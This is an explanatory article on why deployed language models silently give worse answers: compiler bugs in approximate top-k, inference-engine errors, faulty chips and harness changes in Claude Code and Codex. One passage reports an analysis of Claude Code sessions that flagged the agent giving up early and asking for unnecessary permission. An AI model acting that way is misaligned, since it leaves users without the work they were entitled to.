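Chern and colleagues use this as their estimate of recall, the share of the true top $K$ that the program finds. The user sets a target recall, and the program calculates how many bins it needs. In JAX, the Google programming library that offers this operation, the default target is 95%, which requires at least 761 bins for the top 40 tokens. The second stage then sorts 761 scores instead of 100,000.

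The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because it counts both tokens as lost when they share a bin, although one of them survives. Samaga and colleagues derived a bound that needs only half as many bins for the same recall. By their bound, with 761 bins, average recall of the top 40 would be about 97.5%, so about one token would be missing instead of two.

What matters for sampling is which tokens go missing. A token survives unless a more probable one shares its bin. The token in second place has only one rival to avoid, and the token in 40th place has 39. With 761 bins, this gives:

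| True rank of token | Chance that the method loses it |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.13% |
| 10th | 1.2% |
| 40th | 5.0% |

The approximation can never drop the most probable token, because that token has the highest score in whichever bin it falls into. It therefore looked safe for sampling. Anthropic says it had accepted possible inaccuracies in the least probable tokens, which should not affect quality. This slightly understates the possible error, since the method can occasionally drop the second most probable token too, but that is unlikely and usually has little effect. A result without the most probable token, however, must come from a bug.

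The formula also assumes that tokens fall into bins at random, but in a language model, a token's number in the vocabulary fixes its position in the list of scores. If the compiler always assigns positions to bins in the same way, two tokens that share a bin will collide every time both are likely. The 95% target would then hold only as an average over many different sentences.

Ties also complicate top-$K$ selection. According to JAX's documentation, when several equal values could fill the last places, which ones are chosen depends on the implementation. Exact scores would rarely tie, but rounding to bf16 creates many ties.

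### Why the bug came and went

The top-k bug was very hard to diagnose. Anthropic found that its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The sensitivity to batch size probably arises because XLA generates machine code for arrays of a particular size, and the number of requests in a batch is one of the array's dimensions. The same source code can therefore produce different machine code for different batch sizes. For example, Chern and colleagues say their program needs an extra masking step when the number of items is not a power of two. A mistake in a step like that would appear only at some sizes.

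Requests join and leave a batch between tokens, so a bug that occurs only at certain batch sizes might affect a few tokens in the middle of an answer but not the ones before or after.

Neighbouring operations can affect approximate top-k because of fusion. Writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back takes time, so a compiler tries to combine several operations into one kernel that passes the numbers on directly. The first stage of approximate top-k is designed for this and can often run as part of the matrix multiplication before it, using units that would otherwise be idle. The machine code for top-k therefore depends on what the compiler has combined it with. Chern and colleagues even leave the exact assignment of scores to bins up to the compiler. An engineer who changes a line elsewhere in the program can end up with a different version of top-k without having touched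 it.

Debugging tools can have the same effect. Inspecting an intermediate result may require writing it to memory, which can stop the compiler from combining the operations before and after it. The engineer is then examining a different program, which may not have the bug. Programmers call a bug that disappears when someone looks for it a heisenbug.

Anthropic's best clue was that the same code gave correct results on an ordinary CPU. This suggested that the code was right and that XLA had translated it wrongly for the TPU, an error known as a miscompilation. Anthropic sent a short program that reproduced the bug to the XLA engineers who had developed the algorithm. Neither company seems to have published the actual mistake in the compiler, so the explanation above is likely but unconfirmed.

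Roune, who was the software lead for Google's TPUv3 chip, wrote that approximate top-k was a new operation that "evidently didn't receive as much testing as it needed". It wasn't very new, since Chern and colleagues had released it three years earlier, but it was probably used much less than multiplication or addition. Roune considers intermittent correctness errors the worst kind of software bug, because the system seems to work and the errors may not occur during testing. He also thinks XLA is the most thoroughly tested machine-learning compiler. If he is right, other compilers probably contain more bugs like this.

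Some recent evidence suggests that compilers have many undiscovered miscompilations. In *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, Lebar (2026), who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, describes spending more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that searched compiler code for mistakes. Lebar says the agents found hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and that many were miscompilations. Some of the plausible bugs may not be real, and a real bug in a rarely used part of LLVM might never affect a language model. But a change in sampling code can expose a bug that was rarely triggered before, as happened at Anthropic.

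Random testing is a poor way to find bugs that appear only in rare cases, because a bug that is a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many attempts to find. Theorem Labs' *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* claims that analysing the program's structure first makes the computation needed grow only with the logarithm of the bug's rarity, so each thousandfold increase in rarity adds the same amount of work. The claim is promising, but Theorem Labs knew which bug it was looking for when it chose the demonstration.

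### Rollbacks and exact top-k

Anthropic first saw the top-k bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and rolled back the change there on 12 September. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 after a long investigation, but rolled back the change there too as a precaution.

The table lists what is known about both TPU faults. Neither fault affected customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

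| Fault | Model | Began | Ended | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 August | 28 August | Confirmed |
| Improbable tokens | Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | Confirmed |
| Missing top token | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September | Confirmed |
| Missing top token | Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 12 September | Complaints fitted the bug |
| Missing top token | Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August, if at all | No date published | Anthropic could not reproduce it |

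Anthropic became less certain that the top-k bug had affected Sonnet 4 as it learned more. On 9 September, its status page listed the model as affected, without qualification, and gave 5 September as the end date. In the postmortem, published eight days later, Anthropic said only that the bug could have affected some Sonnet 4 requests. This may be partly because Sonnet 4 had other problems at the same time. A bad answer from it on 30 August could have come from a server meant for long contexts, from the TPU misconfiguration or possibly from the top-k bug, and a user's complaint would rarely be enough to tell which.

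The company published no figures for how many requests either TPU fault affected. It did publish figures for the routing error, where it only had to count the requests that went to the wrong server. To count missing tokens, it would have needed the correct result for each token, but it had run only the faulty calculation.

Anthropic has since switched to exact top-k, which always finds the true top tokens, and now runs some related operations in fp32. While investigating the bug, it found that exact top-k was much faster than when it first chose the approximation. It accepted the small loss of efficiency that remained. Anthropic was also working with the XLA engineers to fix the compiler, since other users of approximate top-k would still need the fix.

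The fix, which replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k, also changed Claude's outputs slightly, because the two can include different tokens near the top-p threshold. Anthropic warned that, in rare cases, customers who had carefully chosen a top-p value might want to adjust it.

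## Errors in the model's computation: engine code and faulty chips

Exact top-k doesn't help when the inference engine computes the wrong logits. This can happen even with correct weights, because the engine's code determines how to combine them. Developers of engines such as vLLM and SGLang, another popular open-source engine, rewrite each model's code to make it faster. A mistake in the rewrite can produce a program that runs without errors but doesn't match the model that was trained.

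### Gemma 3 and the sliding window

This happened with Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. One result was the sandwich order that came to $100 instead of $29. Gu and colleagues attribute the fault to how vLLM handles attention, the operation that lets a model use earlier tokens.

For each token, a layer compares that token with the earlier ones and gives each of them a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. It then takes a weighted average of their value vectors from the key-value cache. If $a_{t,s}$ is the weight that the token at position $t$ gives to position $s$, and $v_s$ is the value vector at $s$, the result is

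$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} a_{t,s}\,v_s$$

Attending to every earlier token takes a lot of compute and memory in long texts. In sliding-window attention, a layer attends only to the most recent $W$ tokens. The attention sum at position $t$ then starts at $t-W+1$ instead of 1, and the engine can delete older tokens from that layer's cache.

A model that used only sliding layers would have trouble using information from far back in the text, so Gemma 3 combines them with global layers, which attend to all the earlier text, as NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 with Variable Sliding Window Attention* explains. In the version with 27 billion parameters, the window is 1,024 tokens and every sixth layer is global, for a total of 10 out of 62. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the key-value cache is about 17% of the size it would be if every layer were global.

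vLLM applied the window to every layer. Suppose the model has reached token 3,000, and a global layer would normally give 60% of its weight to a name at position 500. With the window on, the layer can't see the name, so it divides all of its weight among the last 1,024 tokens. The result is a vector of the right size with the wrong contents, and later layers process it as usual.

Information about the name could still reach distant positions by moving through several layers, each of which can carry it forward by up to 1,023 positions. But Gemma 3 had global layers throughout its training, so it never had to learn to relay everything this way.

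Gemma 3's accuracy fell by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. Developers misdiagnosed the problem for months.

The bug's large effect on HellaSwag is surprising, because a HellaSwag question is only a few sentences long, and a window of 1,024 tokens should make no difference to a prompt shorter than that. One possible reason is that testers often put solved examples before the question, and ten of them could fill the window. If so, the effect would disappear when someone ran the test without examples, which would have made the bug harder to diagnose. Another possibility is that vLLM applied the sliding layers' position settings to Gemma 3's global layers, which need different ones. That would have hurt prompts of any length. Gu and colleagues don't discuss why the effect was so large.

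The developers evidently knew that the layers differ, because one version of vLLM's code for Gemma 3 uses each layer's number to determine whether it should use the window. But two pieces of code that each look reasonable could still produce the fault together. One guess is that the Gemma code leaves the window setting blank for global layers and another part of the engine treats a blank as "use the model's default", which would give every layer the window.

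AI coding agents also had trouble with this bug. Gu and colleagues gave two general-purpose agents the bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the fault. Both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. Each made five attempts and could name three suspected components per attempt. One of the ten attempts found the faulty component. Ekka, a diagnosis tool that Gu and colleagues built, found it in all five of its attempts.

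SGLang also had a bug with Gemma 3, setting the wrong window size. The model produced garbage, so it was at least obvious that something had broken.

### Splitting, loading and rounding

Splitting a model across several chips creates more opportunities for error. Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, lost accuracy in vLLM when the engine split each layer's work between chips. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a dimension mismatch in a normalization step, which divides a vector by the typical size of its entries (the square root of the average of their squares).

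Normalization depends on which numbers go into that average. In a made-up example, the vector (1, 1, 7, 7) has a typical size of 5, so normalization gives (0.2, 0.2, 1.4, 1.4). If two chips each hold half of the vector and normalize only their own half, the first divides by 1 and the second by 7. Both chips do their arithmetic correctly, but the result is (1, 1, 1, 1), which loses the difference between the halves.

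An inference engine can fail to load some of a model's weights even when the weights file is intact. When SGLang ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, in two stages on separate chips, it did not load the final layer's weights onto the second chip, so the model gave incorrect results.

In another case, vLLM kept a running total in bf16 for a model that turns text into vectors for search, and rounding errors built up. bf16 is too imprecise for running totals. A program that counts by adding 1 gets stuck at 256, because the next number bf16 can represent is 258 and 257 rounds back down to 256.

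Gu and colleagues found these faults by comparing the engines with their reference implementation, Hugging Face's Transformers library, which may have errors of its own. In *Bug Report*, a post on Hugging Face's website, a user describes a problem with Gemma 4 and prompts that contain an image. Padding tokens are blanks that bring all the prompts in a batch to the same length. When the software added exactly seven of them, the model wrote something like an image caption instead of following the instruction. The user hadn't established whether the trigger was the seven blanks or the total length of 289 tokens, and the report is unconfirmed.

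### Two surveys of engine bugs

Liu and colleagues collected their 929 bugs of every kind from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM. They started with 2,488 resolved reports that developers had marked as bugs on the projects' GitHub pages. They drew a random sample of each engine's reports and removed those that were not really bugs or had too little detail. Two of the researchers labelled half of the remaining bugs together, then labelled the rest separately and agreed almost every time.

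Their most quoted finding is that over 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash. That figure includes engines that froze, ran slowly or failed to perform some feature, so it is not the share of silent errors. Only 13% of the bugs produced wrong or unexpected output, or 18% of those that appeared while an engine was serving requests.

| Symptom | All phases | While serving requests |
|---|---|---|
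| Crash | 603 (65%) | 363 (55%) |
| Unexpected output | 122 (13%) | 121 (18%) |
| Failure of a feature | 107 (11%) | 93 (14%) |
| Abnormal speed or memory use | 53 (6%) | 53 (8%) |
| Freeze | 35 (4%) | 30 (5%) |
| Hidden internal anomaly | 12 (1%) | 4 (1%) |

The total is 932 because a few bugs had more than one symptom. The samples cover different shares of each project's reports, about 68% for llama.cpp and 24% for vLLM, so the combined figures give too much weight to projects with fewer reports. This probably matters little because the mix of symptoms was very similar in all five engines.

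Wrong outputs and crashes tend to have different causes. Liu and colleagues found that problems with the environment, such as a missing library or an incompatible chip, made up about 35% of the causes of crashes but only 10% of the causes of unexpected outputs. About 61% of the causes of unexpected outputs were mistakes in the engine's functions, such as a badly implemented formula. This makes sense because a program can run with a wrong formula but not without a library it needs.

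Gu and colleagues studied only silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. They searched GitHub for bug reports containing words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage", then read the results and discarded irrelevant ones. They found 90 silent errors, 70 of which developers had resolved. Among those 70, the most common symptom was lower benchmark scores. Other errors caused different results for identical inputs, nonsense or endless repetition, or other problems such as malformed JSON and broken tool calls.

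They sorted the causes into four classes:

| Where the fault was | Share | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's general machinery | 30.6% | A speech-recognition model gave wrong output because of how vLLM recorded GPU operations for replay |
| The engine's version of the model | 25.5% | vLLM applied Gemma 3's window to every layer |
| Kernels | 24.5% | Numbers in a 4-bit kernel grew too large for their format |
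| Numerical precision alone | 19.4% | A running total in bf16 accumulated rounding errors |

Gu and colleagues don't give a class for each bug, so the examples here are matched to classes by their descriptions. The first example is not one of the 70 bugs. The percentages can't be shares of 70 bugs, since 30.6% of 70 is not a whole number. They fit 98 labels split 30, 25, 24 and 19, so some bugs presumably got more than one label.

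Faults are spread fairly evenly across the classes, which makes it hard to identify a fault from its symptoms. A drop in a benchmark score could come from any class.

Neither survey shows how often engines give wrong answers, because each counts a bug once, however many replies it spoiled. Both also leave out unresolved bugs when they analyse causes. Gu and colleagues set aside 20 such reports, which may include some of the hardest bugs.

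Both surveys cover only open-source engines, which is the more serious gap. A developer who runs Gemma 3 on vLLM can read the code, try the same prompt in another engine and file a public report, but customers of Anthropic or OpenAI can't do this with the company's internal engine. Its bugs become public only when the company chooses to describe them, so the mix of causes inside these companies could be quite different from the mix in the surveys.

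### Chips that miscalculate

Even if the code is correct, silent data corruption in a chip can produce wrong logits. It has two main causes. Radiation or electrical noise can randomly flip a bit in any chip, which engineers call a soft error. A defect in the silicon can make one particular chip repeatedly get certain calculations wrong.

Facebook, now Meta, began investigating such defects in 2018. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company's engineers identified hundreds of CPUs that corrupted data, and explains that the parts of a CPU that perform calculations have very little error correction. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a program that sometimes computed the size of a non-empty file as 0 and therefore skipped the file. The first visible failure came later, when other software reported missing data.

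Meta has found silent data corruption in about one in a thousand silicon devices, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports how often such chips produce incorrect outputs. (A test escape is a defective chip that passes its manufacturer's tests.) Known defective accelerators running training jobs produced a median of 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. For defective CPUs, the median was 820,000, or about one every 51 days.

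These two rates suggest that a cluster of 16,000 chips would have about 16 defective ones. If each produced a wrong result every 45 days, the cluster would produce roughly 19 in 54 days. Meta reported six silent data corruptions in a training run of that size and length, according to *Silent data corruption*, a researcher's online notes. That is reasonably close, given that the two rates come from different studies, the median does not describe the worst chips, and Meta could count only the corruptions it detected. Google reported such events "every week or two" during training, but did not say exactly how it detected them or whether it caught the small ones.

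These are training figures, and the same rate of errors probably does less damage when a model is serving users. A server that generates 1,000 tokens a second produces almost 3.9 billion tokens in 45 days, so one wrong calculation in that time is trivial compared with the Sonnet 4 routing error. A chip that fails far more often than the median is a bigger concern, because it could produce bad answers for everyone whose requests reach it while barely changing the provider's overall averages.

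### What one wrong number does to a reply

The damage depends on which bits change. In bf16, 0.5 becomes about 0.504 if its last bit flips, which is no worse than ordinary rounding. If the first bit of its exponent flips, it becomes roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, which will probably ruin everything computed from it.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* suggests that checking for infinities and NaN ("not a number") values would catch very few errors of the second kind. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU by fixing individual signals at 0 or 1 while the chip ran 63 small programs. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced an infinity or NaN. Most of the bit-flip events changed more than one bit, so the common method of imitating hardware faults by flipping a single random bit doesn't reproduce them.

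*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) measured the effect on language models by flipping bits during randomly chosen GPU instructions, with 4,000 runs for each model. One fault led to abnormal behaviour in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. If each fault had an independent 21.7% chance of causing trouble, the expected figure for eight would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.217)^8 \approx 0.859$$

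or 85.9%, which is almost exactly the result. The faults don't seem to make each other much worse. It also means that a single fault did nothing noticeable in more than three-quarters of runs. "Abnormal behaviour" includes errors that the system detected, such as crashes, so the share of silently wrong answers must be below 21.7%.

How long an error lasts depends on where it happens. An error in one calculation may change only one token at first, but *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) describes how it can grow into incoherent text or a drift in meaning. If the error gets into the key-value cache, the model reads it again for each new token. This is one reason *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) argues that researchers should study errors in the cache and at each stage of inference separately. Because vLLM reuses cached blocks, a damaged block might also affect several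 users.

A flipped bit in a chip's copy of the weights could last longest, since every reply from that server would use the damaged number until the engine reloaded the model. The original weights would be intact, and other servers would work normally.

Most of this research uses simulated faults, but Ma, Pei and colleagues studied real ones in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). A cloud provider gave them access to machines it had withdrawn from service for corrupting data, and they ran the same training computations on these and on healthy machines. The effects differed between the faulty machines. The errors in each part of the model were usually small, but they could lead training to different final weights and sometimes caused sudden jumps in the training error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner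 and Kao, 2026) likewise found effects ranging from harmless noise to lasting changes in the model's parameters.

An engine serving users doesn't update the weights, so errors can't accumulate in them as they do in training. If real defects mostly cause small errors, many would have the same effect as the rounding differences described earlier. But this is an extrapolation from training, and a large public study of defective chips serving language models would be much better evidence.

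### Finding one bad machine

Tracing corrupted data to a particular device takes extensive engineering (Meta, 2025). A case at OpenAI shows why, even though the fault left much more evidence than a wrong logit would. In early 2026, OpenAI saw strange crashes in Rockset, a service that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and other data. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how engineers first examined a few crashes in great detail. They ruled out a hardware fault because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine.

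This was a mistake, because two unrelated bugs were causing similar crashes at the same time. One was an 18-year-old error in a software library, which could cause crashes on any machine. The other was a single faulty machine. Each time the engineers thought of an explanation for one bug, the crashes from the other seemed to disprove it.

OpenAI made progress when it began studying the crashes together instead of one at a time. ChatGPT wrote a script that sorted a year of core dumps, which are snapshots of a program's memory at the moment it crashes. In one group, the processor's record of its place in memory was off by 8 bytes. These crashes all came from one region, started on a clear date and never happened on virtual machines that had been running for a long time. OpenAI traced them to one physical host in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and they stopped when it took the host out of use.

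Several weeks of stress tests on that host failed to reproduce the fault, so a provider can't be sure that a suspicious machine is healthy just because it passes such tests. The evidence that this host was faulty was mainly statistical, and OpenAI had it only because every crash left a core dump. If the host had been running a language model and had produced slightly wrong logits, it would have left no core dumps.

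### Older hardware in Codex

OpenAI used statistics in a similar way when users complained about Codex in autumn 2025. Tibo reports that, besides the bug in constrained sampling, the team found "slight performance issues" with some of its older hardware, which it removed from the fleet.

The team ran its standard tests separately on each type of hardware and found that the older machines did slightly worse. It also trained models to predict whether people would keep using Codex from hour to hour, based on details such as the software version, the time of day, the group of servers and the hardware. This analysis gave the test results "some support". It would be weak evidence by itself, because people might also stop using Codex if the older machines were slower or served a busier region.

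OpenAI didn't say what caused the problem, which hardware was involved, how much worse the answers were or how many people got them. A problem shared by a whole type of hardware seems more likely to come from something its machines have in common, such as their kernels or the way they round numbers, than from chips becoming less reliable with age. If so, the chips may have been working correctly, and the fault would belong with the engine bugs.

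## Errors in the context and settings passed to the model

A model can also give worse answers when the engine and chips work correctly but the harness, the software around the model, supplies the wrong text or settings. A harness such as Claude Code or Codex builds the model's prompt, keeps the conversation history and runs tools, like a file editor, for the model. If the harness leaves something out of the prompt, the engine still calculates the next token correctly, but from an incomplete prompt.

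Errors in the context and settings passed to a model look the same to a user as a bad kernel or a misrouted request. In March and April 2026, a growing number of people complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic said its API and inference layer were unaffected, so developers who used the same models through their own software should not have had these problems.

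| Change | Began | Ended | Models | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Deliberate trade-off |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Coding error |
| Length limit in the prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Deliberate instruction with an unexpected side effect |

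The first two problems could have affected the same user at once for 12 days. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three should have affected anyone. A user could therefore have correctly judged Claude Code to be bad in early April, fine the next week and bad again the week after.

### Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code

Recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting influences how much. Claude Code originally ran Opus 4.6 at high effort, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic found in tests that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so it made medium the default. It explained the change in a message in the product, and users could switch back with a command.

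How much a lower effort setting reduces performance depends on the task. @IT's *AIへの「念のためプロンプト」はもう逆効果 Claudeのトークンを浪費する6つのアンチパターン*, a Japanese news report on Anthropic's advice to developers, gives figures for two newer models. On the 50 hardest tasks of a coding benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 30.9% at maximum effort and 11.5% at low effort. On a set of very hard exam questions, raising Fable 5.1 from extra-high to maximum effort increased the cost by 46% and the score by only half a point, which is within the normal variation between runs. Neither comparison covers the change that Claude Code's users experienced, which was between high and medium effort on Opus 4.6.

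On easy tasks, the effort setting may not affect how well a model does. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one model at low, medium and high effort on a small coding task and ten maths and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, and on the coding task high effort took about 50% longer than low effort. Someone who tried Claude Code on a similar task in March might have concluded that it was as good as before and faster.

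People doing harder work noticed a difference. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. An automatic check for behaviour such as giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission recorded no violations in early March, but about ten a day afterwards.

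That timing fits the effort change, but Laurenzo linked the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Anthropic replied that the update changed only what Claude Code displayed. Laurenzo may have noticed a real decline but misidentified its cause. However, Laurenzo also said the decline began around February, before any of the three changes. Opus 4.6 was released that month with a feature that lets it decide how long to think, which could have contributed.

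Anthropic chose and announced the lower default, so it was not a silent error, but many users probably never made a decision about it. Most people stayed on medium even after Anthropic added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector. The company eventually called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

Anthropic also said in its account that it never intentionally degrades its models. This is true if "models" means the weights, since the same model was available at high effort throughout. But Anthropic knowingly chose a default that made answers slightly worse on average. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* connects the episode to a shortage of computing power across the industry. Anthropic's stated reasons for the default were long waits and users' usage limits, though less reasoning also saves the company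 computing power.

### Reasoning deleted on every turn

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic also stores a conversation's key-value cache between messages and deletes it after a period of inactivity. If someone returns after that, the engine has to process the whole conversation again.

On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to drop all but the most recent block of reasoning from the context once, when the session resumed. Because of a coding error, it kept doing this on every turn for the rest of the session.

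Suppose a user sends three messages, takes a two-hour break and then sends four more, and Claude produces one block of reasoning for each message. The table lists the earlier blocks Claude can see as it answers each message. The middle column assumes that new reasoning accumulates as usual after the single deletion.

| Message | Intended design | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
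| 4th, after the break | 3 | 3 |
| 5th | 3, 4 | 4 |
| 6th | 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 7th | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |

The context still included the user's messages, Claude's replies and the edits it had made, but not Claude's reasons for those replies and edits. Suppose block 4 recorded that an apparently unused function should be kept because another program needed it. That reason would still be in the context when Claude answered the fifth message but not when it answered the sixth, so it might then delete the function.

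A single message can lead to many steps, each with its own reasoning. If the user sent a follow-up while Claude was using a tool, that counted as a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning behind the task it was working on. People said Claude was forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

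The bug also made conversations more expensive, when Anthropic had wanted to make them cheaper. An engine can reuse a cache only up to the first point where the new prompt differs from the old one, because the keys and values after that point depend on the text before them. On Anthropic's platform, the reused part has to match byte for byte, according to @IT. Normally each request is the previous one with text added to the end, so nearly all of it matches. With the bug, each request was also missing a block of reasoning that the previous request had contained.

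For example, suppose a conversation has 100,000 tokens, the next message adds 2,000, and a cached token counts for a tenth of a new one. (These numbers are invented.) The request normally costs as much as

$$0.1 \times 100{,}000 + 2{,}000 = 12{,}000$$

new tokens. If the engine can't reuse any of the cache, the cost is 102,000, or 8.5 times as much. This is the worst case. The missing block was usually near the end of the conversation, so an engine that could reuse everything before it would have had much less to recompute. Anthropic gave no figures, but it believes these cache misses explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

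It also didn't measure how much worse Claude's answers became. The closest available comparison is OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games. The benchmark's official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history became too long. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with that harness, and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead.

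This comparison probably overstates the damage in Claude Code. OpenAI changed both settings between its two figures, so they don't isolate the effect of keeping the reasoning. Claude also kept its latest reasoning block, and success in a game with hidden rules depends unusually heavily on what the player has already worked out. OpenAI also had an interest in a higher score. Still, the effect is in the expected direction.

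OpenAI's improved setup also used a sixth as many output tokens, partly because the model no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before every move. If Claude also had to repeat reasoning it had lost, that would have used up users' limits faster too. Anthropic mentions only the cache misses as a cause.

### A limit on words

The third change was to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that the harness places before the conversation. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail.

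Anthropic found no problem in several weeks of testing and released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It then tested the prompt on a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines to see what each one did. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

A drop on one evaluation out of many could easily be chance, although a drop in two models is more convincing. Anthropic hasn't published the evaluation's size or normal variation. The word limit could plausibly cause a drop, because Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, and a model that has to explain its plan in 25 words has less to read at the next step.

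Anthropic wrote the instruction to deal with a tendency of the newer model, but also added it to the prompt for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so the prompt changed even for users who hadn't switched models. The company now tells its engineers to restrict such changes to the model they are meant for.

It's debatable whether this was a silent error. The instruction was deliberate, but unlike with the lower effort setting, Anthropic did not knowingly accept a loss of quality. The effect on coding resembles a bug more than a trade-off.

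### Summaries and stray newlines in Codex

When a long conversation fills the context window, a harness has to remove something. Codex asks the model to summarise the conversation, then clears the history and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. In the autumn 2025 investigation that also found the constrained sampling bug, the Codex team confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.

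One problem was that Codex could summarize an earlier summary, and details lost in one summary could not be recovered in the next. OpenAI did not publish its results, but as a hypothetical example, if each summary kept 90% of the important details, only 59% would remain after five rounds. OpenAI changed Codex to avoid these recursive summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

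Compaction helped in the puzzle games because the alternative was dropping the oldest messages, which loses more information than summarizing them. It hurt in Codex, where the alternative was keeping the full conversation.

A growing share of Codex sessions used compaction, so the average user could have got worse results even if OpenAI had changed nothing. People were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and the team's tests favoured simpler setups. Tibo reports that the investigation found no single large problem and attributes the complaints to changing habits and smaller faults.

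The team found a much smaller difference in the Responses API, the layer that converts Codex's requests into tokens for the engine. After reviewing more than 100 code changes and comparing the tokens that different versions had sent over several months, the team identified two extra newline characters around the part of the prompt that describes the available tools.

OpenAI concluded that the newlines did not affect performance, which is believable because models see text with all kinds of spacing during training. The newlines would still have changed the logits slightly, and probably some individual answers, so this conclusion can only mean that the answers were no worse on average. Other small formatting differences, such as a wrong chat template, can be harmful.

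### Missing library paths

The Codex team missed another fault, which had reached users on 1 October 2025 in version 0.43.0 of the command-line tool. John Zachary Fitch, a user, traced it in January 2026. He reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that it affected the programs that Codex ran on users' own computers.

Many programs rely on shared libraries, such as fast routines for matrix arithmetic. An environment variable, usually `LD_LIBRARY_PATH` on Linux, can specify where a program looks for them. Attackers can abuse such variables to make a program load malicious code, so Codex deleted them as soon as it started. The programs Codex launched therefore ran without these variables, and some could not find their fast libraries and silently used slow ones instead.

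In Fitch's test, a matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, or about 11 times as long. Fitch also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times when work moved from a GPU to the CPU, but gives no individual measurements. The fault affected only people whose computers depended on these variables, and the same program ran normally in their own terminals. The fault was hard to trace because the deletion happened before Codex's logging started.

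OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January, one day after Fitch reported the cause. In the release notes for version 0.80.0, as Fitch reproduces them, OpenAI mentions the library paths and thanks Fitch for the "detailed investigation and write-up". This supports Fitch's account of the cause and the fix but doesn't confirm the slowdown figures, and Fitch's page is partly addressed to recruiters.

The fault could affect the model's behavior without directly changing the model or its prompt, because a coding agent (a model that carries out a task by using tools) acts on what its tools return. If a test that normally takes 30 seconds takes more than five minutes, it may time out, and the model may start fixing code that was never broken. Tibo had noted a few sessions in which Codex kept retrying tasks with longer time limits, and attributed this to the model's persistence. The library fault was already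 in Codex at the time, so it could have caused some of these retries, though nobody seems to have checked.

### Reasoning that stops at 516 tokens

In late June 2026, the developer vguptaa45 reported in *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering* that GPT-5.5 in Codex often used exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The report covers 390,195 responses from 865 sessions. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* repeats its main figures: a rate of 44% for GPT-5.5, 19.8% for GPT-5.4, 0.34% for GPT-5.2 and zero for GPT-5.3-Codex.

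The 44% is a share of only those responses that used at least 516 reasoning tokens. The 3,363 responses that used exactly 516 tokens made up less than 1% of all responses.

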